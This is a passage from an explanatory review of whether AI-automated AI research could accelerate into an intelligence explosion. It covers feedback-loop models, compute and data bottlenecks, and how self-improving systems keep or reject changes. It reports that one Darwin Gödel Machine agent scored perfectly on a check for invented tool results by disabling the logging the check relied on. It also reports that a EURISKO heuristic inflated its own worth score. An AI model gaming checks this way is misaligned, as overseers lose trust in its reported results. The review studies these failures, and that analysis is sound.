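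The threshold makes intuitive sense. At a return of 1, research effort must grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency just to keep the pace constant. Gaining one ECI point through algorithms takes about 17% more efficiency, so the better model has to supply about 17% more research effort. (The 15% is the same number on a logarithmic scale, and the 17% is the ordinary percentage.)

To see whether models were adding that much, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points less. Estimates of AI uplift at that time were not clearly above zero. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold uplift. A factor of four over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be e^(16/6.5), or about twelvefold.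 The strength of the loop is therefore about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues attach several caveats to this result:

- The fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, because the staff were judging their own productivity. (How to measure uplift properly is a subject of its own.)
- It applies to human work, which is only part of research effort. One estimate that the paper cites puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.
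- The return of 1 uses a growth rate for algorithms estimated in 2024, and the inputs have changed since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.
- The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. One study found that they had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the gains may require more training compute to take effect.
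- The effect of capability on research is probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The threshold is a loose estimate that shifts with its inputs. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. With that figure, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point. The reported 9% would then be enough.

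The 9% is also an average. If the first eight points had added nothing to research and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold uplift, each of those last eight would have been worth 19%, above the threshold of 17% in ordinary percentages. Nobody has published data that would show whether the gains were concentrated like this.

Another method in the paper points in the opposite direction. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more AI labour. This increases only the part of research effort that AI labour supplies, which the paper measures by AI labour's share of research spending. For one point to raise total effort by 15%, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. No laboratory had published this share, but according to the paper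 it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

The loop was probably too weak in mid-2026 to sustain an acceleration, since the fourfold uplift was a generous estimate of the gain in both human productivity and research effort. This conclusion is far from secure, because a different estimate of how fast algorithms improve could reverse it.

### Recursive criticality

The calibration treats everything that happens between a model's suggestion and the finished successor as part of one elasticity. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the loss along the way. His measure of capability is logarithmic, based on how far the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. He then defines a reproduction number for improvements, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

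*R* = *χa*/*σ*

The gain *a* is how much one more unit of capability would raise research productivity if nothing were lost. The fraction *χ*, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the share of that gain left after testing, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate *σ* is how much productivity falls because the same unit of progress has used up easier discoveries. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and dies away if *R* is below 1.

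Suppose *a* is 0.3, *σ* is 0.2 and half of the potential gain survives. *R* is then 0.5 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.75. If the laboratory reorganises its testing and integration so that 80% survives, *R* rises to 1.2 without any change in the models. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold just by losing less of the gain during testing and integration. It could also fall short with excellent models if most of their suggestions never reached the next model.

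The formula does not include the general speed of research. Hiring more people or buying more chips makes useful discoveries arrive sooner, but it also uses up the easy ones sooner. In Burtsev's basic model, the speed of progress therefore does not prove whether *R* exceeds 1. Even an *R* just above 1 may at first look like an ordinary improvement in pace.

His model also includes the delay before a gain produces a better research model. A small lead over the path the laboratory would otherwise have followed can grow at most *R*-fold in each delay period, however fast the research is. With *R* = 1.2 and a six-month delay, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double.

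Burtsev expects a period with *R* above 1 to end as a research approach runs out of good ideas and *σ* rises. A new approach, such as a better network design, could start another period. Two laboratories can also cross the threshold together when neither could alone. If each has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.3 from the other's, their combined number is 1.1.

Burtsev simulates the path to AGI (broad competence at economically or scientifically relevant tasks) and on to superintelligence. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. Feedback that always stays below the threshold brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by 22. In the strongest scenario, the gap between them shrinks to under six months. Burtsev makes clear that these figures are not forecasts. He chose the 24 years to match expert surveys, and the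 72-year gap follows from his assumption that difficulty rises steeply towards a fixed limit. The simulations are useful because they show that feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can still save a lot of time.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

Each turn of the feedback loop takes time because developers must train and test a model before it can help with the next. Ord calls this the generation time. It may be seconds for an AI that rewrites its own scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools), months for a better training process, and decades for a new way of making chips. He argues that economic models neglect generation time, and that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

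If a laboratory releases one model a year and each release multiplies algorithmic efficiency by a finite amount, efficiency is finite at every date and its curve has no vertical asymptote, however fast the multiplier grows. For example, if the first release doubles efficiency and the next three multiply it by 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The curve looks as if it is heading for an asymptote, even though it has none.

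Infinite growth in finite time requires infinitely many turns of the loop in that time, so the generation times must shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Halving the generation time at every turn is quick enough, but dividing the first generation time by two, three, four and so on is not. Larger improvements per turn can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord proves that when the sum is finite, each turn needs to add only a fixed amount, or even a slowly shrinking one, as long as the total grows without limit.

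He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold within seconds, but the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes it good at research, and those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. If one turn of the main loop never takes less than three months, the equation becomes unreliable once doubling times fall to that length, because it assumes that gains feed back at once. In the table for *E* = 1.2, this happens after about ten doublings, roughly 70 months from the start. Growth might continue to accelerate after that, but the asymptote at 93 months disappears.

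In the scenario Ord considers most plausible, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It then accelerates, but only while automation is shortening the generation time. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, until it levels off near some limit on capability.

He also shows that the equation for *A* makes an asymptote seem too easy to reach, even if improvement is continuous. The equation allows the speed of improvement to depend only on a power of *A*, so any *E* above 1 produces an asymptote. If the speed is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen in research if the number of AI researchers grew with *A* and each became slightly more productive as colleagues were added.

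A measured elasticity above 1 is therefore some evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, but it cannot prove that an explosion in the strict sense is under way, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. A measurement below 1 cannot rule out an explosion either, because the elasticity may rise later.

Measurement error makes it hard to tell even whether progress is accelerating. In the first table, the doubling time changes by only about 15% from one doubling to the next. Forethought reports that Epoch AI's estimate for training language models was a doubling about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Two or three doublings measured this roughly would not be enough to distinguish an *E* of 0.8 from one of 1.2.

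### Where the models agree and differ

For progress to accelerate in three of these models, the research gained from an improvement must outweigh the added difficulty of the next. Forethought writes this condition as *r* > 1 and Burtsev as *R* > 1, while Cunningham and colleagues require the product of three factors to exceed 1. If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles research effort on the same chips, so two of those factors multiply to 1. The third factor, the return to research, must then exceed 1, which is Forethought's condition.

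Forethought's optimistic report and the cautious 2026 calibration are therefore compatible. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation, while the calibration estimates what partly automated laboratories had achieved so far. Replacing the calibration's return of 1 with Forethought's central figure of 1.4 raises the strength of the loop from 0.56 to about 0.79, still below 1. The rest of the difference comes from how much a more capable model adds to research while people still do part of it. If each new model takes over more of the work, the loop's strength could exceed 1 well before full automation. But if the tasks left to people matter most, full automation may be a long way off, and estimates of what would follow it are not much use for predicting the next few years.

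The models also differ in where they draw the boundary of the feedback loop. Burtsev's two-laboratory case shows that a loop measured inside one company may look too weak to sustain itself even when the industry as a whole is above the threshold. The 2026 calibration mixes the two levels because it takes its figure for algorithmic growth from the whole field but its fourfold uplift from Anthropic.

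Ord disagrees with the usual economic models mainly about what happens above the threshold. He thinks strong feedback normally produces acceleration without an asymptote, and that a true singularity is a special case that requires generation times to shrink toward zero. He does not find this especially reassuring, because even if automation only made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

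## Whether computing power, data and experiments set the limit

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 treats AI research as a product of labour alone. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas and data to train their models, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that limits on either could slow software progress. If a laboratory ran a million AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips. Some models of the feedback loop don't cover this possibility. Tadepalli, for example, leaves the compute needed for experiments and training to future work.

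### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Suppose a team has ten ideas and enough chips to test one. If careful thought can identify the best idea, labour substitutes for compute, because thinking saves the team nine experiments. If nobody can tell which idea will work without trying it, labour and compute are complements, and adding researchers doesn't help without more chips.

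Economists describe the range between these cases with a constant-elasticity production function. For research effort *F*, research compute *K* and labour *L*, it is

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *γ* is the weight of compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about *σ*% more compute per researcher. The table shows how research effort changes from a starting value of 1 if the two inputs have equal weight and only labour grows.

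| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 501 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With perfect substitutes, ten times the labour gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times the effort, while with no substitution the extra labour adds nothing. If *σ* is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise research effort above a fixed ceiling. The ceiling may be hard to notice at first. Ten times the labour gives 2.4 times the effort at *σ* = 0.7 and 4.6 times at *σ* = 2.58, but with a thousand times the labour, effort is more than seventy times as high at *σ* = 2.58 as at *σ* = 0.7.

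Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to a feedback loop in which AI can do all the labour and the stock of chips stays constant. If *σ* is above 1, progress still accelerates when *r* exceeds 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* must first be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at about a third, with compute making up the rest, which would reduce Forethought's central estimate of *r* from 1.4 to 0.47. If *σ* is below 1, the growth rate can keep rising only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

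### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought far more compute per employee. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of its staff numbers, pay, GPU rental price and compute use.

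In the baseline version, the estimate of *σ* is 2.58, so compute and labour are good substitutes. The other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may learn little about a flagship model from an experiment on one a thousand times smaller, so informative experiments may have to grow along with the flagship. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each laboratory's research compute by the compute it used for training, to estimate how many near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimate of *σ* in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

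Whitfill and Wu cannot say which version is right. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

The experiment-based version has its own serious weakness, which is that it assumes a constant ratio of research compute to training compute. No laboratory publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, though it is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. Any other constant ratio would give the same result, but a ratio that varied could change it. The 2024 figure is also in doubt, since the estimate that 90%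 of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments that year implies a ratio of nine to one. Some of the discrepancy may come from what each source counts as training.

The baseline result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 under a different method, though it stayed well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu restricted the data to recent years or to DeepMind. They describe the lower figure as qualitatively similar, but in theory any value below 1 imposes a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times the original effort, so it would hardly matter at first.

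### Whether experiments can get cheaper

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson lists reasons to expect weak bottlenecks. He was responding to an Epoch AI post that took a *σ* of 0.7 from American manufacturing. If that value held for AI research, unlimited AI labour could make progress only five or six times faster. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate *σ* from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could multiply AI labour by many powers of ten. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best.

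Abundant AI researchers could also save compute directly by designing better experiments, stopping failing runs early and optimising all the software that the experiments use. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below ten implausible, and thinks *σ* most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He concludes that compute would make little difference in the early stages of an explosion, when AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. That seems slightly generous, because at a thousand times the labour, the table gives 10 times the effort for *σ* = 0.83 and 32 times for *σ* = 1, so the lower value already cuts effort to about a third. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

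His best argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of *σ*. This removes both the threefold cut in *r* and the ceiling.

This works only if experiments at a given capability remain informative. A sceptic can reply that the flagship model also uses the better algorithms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from runs that are ever smaller relative to the flagship. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not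 slow.

This answer works only if extrapolation from small runs keeps improving. If researchers can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size of a full-size one, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. But this is a one-time gain, and Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an intelligence explosion stay the same unless AI makes even smaller runs informative.

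### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Some algorithmic improvements save a much larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced. Even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total stayed below 100.

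They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold over the range they tested, and by extrapolation it would reach 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. A better rule for dividing compute between network size and training data also produced a gain that grew with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the team could reconstruct.

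Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years without a new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. If a company keeps the same design and trains it with more compute every year, the design's efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the design is always twice as efficient as the Transformer.

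If part of the historical growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, estimates of *r* based on that history are too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The finding also weakens Davidson's argument about the previous decade. As near-frontier experiments became scarcer, algorithmic progress may have looked steady because growing compute made the Transformer more valuable each year, whether or not researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate.

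Better algorithms would still be useful without more compute. A laboratory with a large, fixed stock of chips would get the full benefit, at that scale, of any new design its AI researchers found. But its old discoveries would no longer gain value automatically from growing compute. It might also overlook designs that look mediocre in small runs, as Gundlach and colleagues warn.

Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with networks of fewer than 30 million weights, by comparing several sizes instead of relying on one. AI researchers could test new designs the same way. But the team already knew that Transformers worked well at scale, and their 352-fold figure is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's results improved with compute. The study also stops in 2023 and excludes the reinforcement learning used to train later reasoning models. That training might depend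 on scale differently.

### Data as a separate limit

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is improvement in data quality. Millidge (2025) argued for this from experience in the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs much better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to a larger set of training data, much of it written to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Forecasters tend to credit algorithms with all the progress that compute does not explain, which would include gains from better data. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs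 on both old and new data to see where the gains come from.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small test that combined seven training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Because these savings overlapped, going from the oldest recipe and data to the newest cut compute about 15-fold, judging by the yearly rate they report, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two figures would give.

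These were small models, and Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot capture. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published work that better datasets gave at most a threefold gain. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how gains are measured, since better data can raise a model's benchmark scores much more than its ability to predict ordinary text.

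How much data would limit a feedback loop depends on the kind of data work. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's test are selections from the same crawl of the web. Researchers improve such a selection by training small models on different versions and comparing the results, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do this too. Data progress might then speed up along with everything else, but choosing better parts of a fixed stock of text can only help so much.

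Collecting data that does not exist yet is much harder to automate. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that much of what AI developers and chip makers know has never been written down. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he expects that the company would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that learning to use such data would take longer still. Several such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over years. Learning more efficiently from data would not remove these delays, because the data would still have to be collected.

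The counterclaim is that AI can make its own training material. A model can generate mathematics problems and keep those whose answers pass a check, and its successor can train on them. It can also help build training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward success and that a model can practise repeatedly. Davidson expects AI researchers to find learning methods that need far less data, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A model that had learned many digital skills in this way might need only a little real-world data to learn others. Cunningham and colleagues mention an earlier study, which argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data.

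So far, training environments depend on scarce experts. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds them for frontier laboratories. He told Transformer that environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions require people who are excellent at attacking models, and that the number available to hire is limited. If companies expand too fast, he says, they get "slop". Using models to simulate messy real-world work is also circular, because a model that understands such work poorly will build a poor simulation of it.

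A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to delay AI's spread into other fields than to stop it from improving algorithms. The narrow loop needs only the skills of AI research, where programs can check much of the work and the human experts already work for the laboratory. The weak point is research judgement, because it may take months to learn whether a decision to pursue one idea over another was right. Even a laboratory that records all its experiments therefore gathers few examples of such decisions.

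More intelligence does not shorten every wait in research, either. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The waits are longer outside computing. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because safety concerns limit how quickly developers can test them on real roads.

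### Money that buys more compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If better AI earns more money, and that money pays for more chips and data, then improving AI helps to remove the limits on further improvement.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network of sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, research raises output, which finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks, provided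 AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a related condition, which requires the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops to add up to more than 1. Their estimate for the research loop in 2026 works out at about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.44. Nobody has good estimates of the five additional elasticities that the condition requires, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% more capability brings in 0.5% more revenue, and 1% more of both training compute and data raises capability by 0.6%. The loop through training then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and extra chips for experiments and for running AI researchers would have to contribute more than 0.14.

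The economic loop makes a permanent shortage of compute less likely, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to take longer than the research loop because it depends on sales, investment and construction. One company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if every AI company does so at once, prices rise and a given increase in revenue buys fewer chips until manufacturers build new factories. An explosion through this route would give more warning than one confined to software.

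### An experiment on labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data about how much compute limits progress. They propose giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the effects of staff and model size. Nobody can separate these effects in historical data, because the laboratories with the most compute also tend to have the most staff and the largest models.

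To measure substitution directly, the experiment should also vary labour. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because a laboratory can start the same agent on the same problem many times. Some teams would get ten times as many agents, some ten times as much compute for experiments, some both and some neither. If ten times the agents with unchanged compute made algorithms improve four or five times faster, labour and compute would look like good substitutes. If the extra agents helped only the teams that also had extra compute, labour and compute would look like strong complements.

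The laboratory would then have to test the winning algorithms in larger training runs. Otherwise the experiment would show only that agents can find improvements for small models, which is not the point in dispute. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how well small-scale results carry over to large runs and on how much software progress comes from data. Patel and Han's test is an early version of the data experiment. Experiments at frontier scale need enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run them.

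## Telling real improvements from apparent ones

An AI system that improves AI will sometimes keep a bad change. In a recursive process, that mistake becomes part of the system that evaluates the next change. Suppose a new training method makes a model better at coding but also more likely to accept weak experimental results. The laboratory adopts the method because coding scores rise. The resulting model then accepts more bad proposals in the next batch, and its successor may be even worse at evaluating them.

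### How errors accumulate

Suppose a system makes 20 changes, and each is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Many flaws would do little harm. A useless data filter, for example, only wastes some compute. The dangerous flaws weaken the system's ability to detect later ones. The changes are then no longer independent, and the probability that each later change is sound falls below 0.95.

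Testing helps a lot if most proposals are good. With a test that catches nine out of ten flawed changes and passes every sound one, only about 0.5% of the changes that pass are flawed, so the probability that 20 accepted changes are all sound rises to 90%. The system needs about 21 proposals, each tested once, to get 20 accepted changes.

Automated search usually produces much worse proposals. Karpathy's agent, for example, kept 20 of 700 changes. If only 5% of proposals are sound, then out of every 100 proposals the same test passes 5 sound changes and 9.5 flawed ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted changes are flawed. For 95% of accepted changes to be sound, the test would have to pass fewer than 3 in every 1,000 flawed proposals.

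Such a strict test takes a lot of compute because scores vary randomly. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point give slightly different scores. If this noise has a standard deviation of 1% and an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best of them will look about 2.5% better than the original. Running each test four times and averaging the results halves the noise but takes four times as much compute.

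Rollback, restoring an earlier version, lets a laboratory test less often. Suppose it has an audit that never misses a flaw. If the audit finds one, the laboratory discards every change since the last audit and starts again from there. The table shows the average time needed to reach 20 sound changes if 95% of changes are sound, each change takes a day and each audit takes a week.

| Changes between audits | Changes made | Audits | Total days |
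|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 168 |
| 5 | 25.8 | 5.2 | 62 |
| 10 | 33.4 | 3.3 | 57 |
| 20 | 55.8 | 2.8 | 75 |

Auditing every change takes far too long, but auditing only at the end means repeating a lot of work. If the audit is perfect, the laboratory can always make the system reliable by spending more time. This stops being true if the audit gets worse along with the system, because the laboratory can restore last month's model only if it can still tell that the model was better.

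### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its rules of thumb, or heuristics, in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. The software that ran the heuristics stayed fixed. Lenat reviewed the results himself and removed the bad ones. With EURISKO's help, he designed fleets that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Simulated battles provided an outside check on those designs.

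The program's internal measure of worth was less dependable. One heuristic rose almost to the top of the scale without discovering anything. Lenat found that it searched for highly valued discoveries and added its own name to the list of heuristics credited with them. A system that relied on these scores would have used this heuristic more and more. Progress continued to depend on Lenat's guidance, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to give computers the everyday knowledge that he thought such programs lacked.

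Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would prevent bad changes by requiring the machine to prove that making a change now is better than keeping its current program and continuing to search for a better change. With such a proof, it may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The proof starts from axioms describing the machine's hardware, environment and goal. If the axioms are true, every change the machine makes has a better expected result than continuing to search.

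The drawback of the Gödel machine is that it rejects every improvement it cannot prove. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) show in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. Neural networks pose a practical obstacle that is at least as serious, because nobody can predict their abilities from the training code. The Gödel machine has therefore been much more influential as an idea than as a program. Later systems still rewrite themselves, but they test each change instead of requiring a proof.

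### Programs built around a language model

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023. It starts with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, keeping the language model and the scoring function fixed. They scored each improver by how well the programs it improved did on their tasks.

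The improver got better over several rounds when GPT-4 was the language model, and it arrived at known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same procedure made the improver worse. The loop could therefore amplify errors as well as gains, depending on the quality of the model's suggestions. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

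The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and three co-authors presented in 2025, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The agent could rewrite its own code for editing files, using tools and checking its work. Its language model and the procedure for choosing which version to develop next stayed fixed. Each new version was tested on a coding benchmark. After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

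The program kept an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and could return to any of them. This is a form of rollback, but it also meant that a change that lowered the score at first could lead to a better agent later. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could not find such improvements because it discarded any change that did not help immediately.

The benchmark measured coding, and the developers assumed that a better coder would also be better at improving its own code. That is reasonable for a coding agent, but it makes every judgment of improvement depend on the score. In a separate experiment, they scored agents on whether they invented the results of tools they had not run, a known fault. One version got a perfect score by disabling the logging that the check used, without fixing the fault. The developers found out because they could trace every change through the archive.

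AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, rewrites other programs instead of itself. Gemini models propose changes to an algorithm, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. People write the evaluator, and the Gemini models stay fixed during the search. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, mention that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and found a better scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

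These gains are more convincing than a benchmark score because Google used them in its own operations. They also came closer to recursion, since AlphaEvolve was speeding up the training of the models that powered it. But the faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only about 1%. The developers called the gains moderate and said feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. The method also works only on problems that a program can score.

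### An internal test that stopped working

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents the larger task of post-training an Nvidia Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. The system ran for several weeks without human intervention. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents wrote data and training recipes, ran the training and evaluated the results. One of the eight repeated the baseline to measure noise. Another agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round.

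Almost everything else stayed fixed. Every round started from the same model and code, which people had checked beforehand, and no agent could alter the evaluation or the basic rules of the search. An earlier version had divided the work among specialised agents that built on each other's unfinished results, like a human research team. It failed, and Shi and colleagues believe this was because hidden variation accumulated along with the intended changes, which made it impossible to compare recipes. This is the accumulation problem in practice. They solved it by starting every round from the same point, which gave up some of the continuity that recursion is supposed to exploit.

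The system had an internal test and could also see its score on the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition:

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the internal and leaderboard scores rose together. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, especially on equation puzzles, where it rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. In round 4, the system therefore looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries with a score of 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87.

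People had already written fixed rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and required the system to watch the gap between the two scores. The agents did useful investigative work within those rules, but they did not have to discover which measure to trust. Shi and colleagues therefore seem too generous in presenting the reversal as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also seems too generous in calling the reversal the first sign from practice that a loop can escape a corrupted measure.

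The leaderboard score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system checked it after each round and the final score is partly the result of selecting for it. The last two gains were only 0.01 each, and Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results for comparison and claim only that the process worked from start to finish.

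### Systems that grade themselves

Without an outside measure, self-improvement loops tend to get stuck or go wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, ranks checks from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run a program, learned judges such as another language model, and a model's own confidence. It reports that self-improvement in these papers was stronger where the checks were more reliable, though it describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

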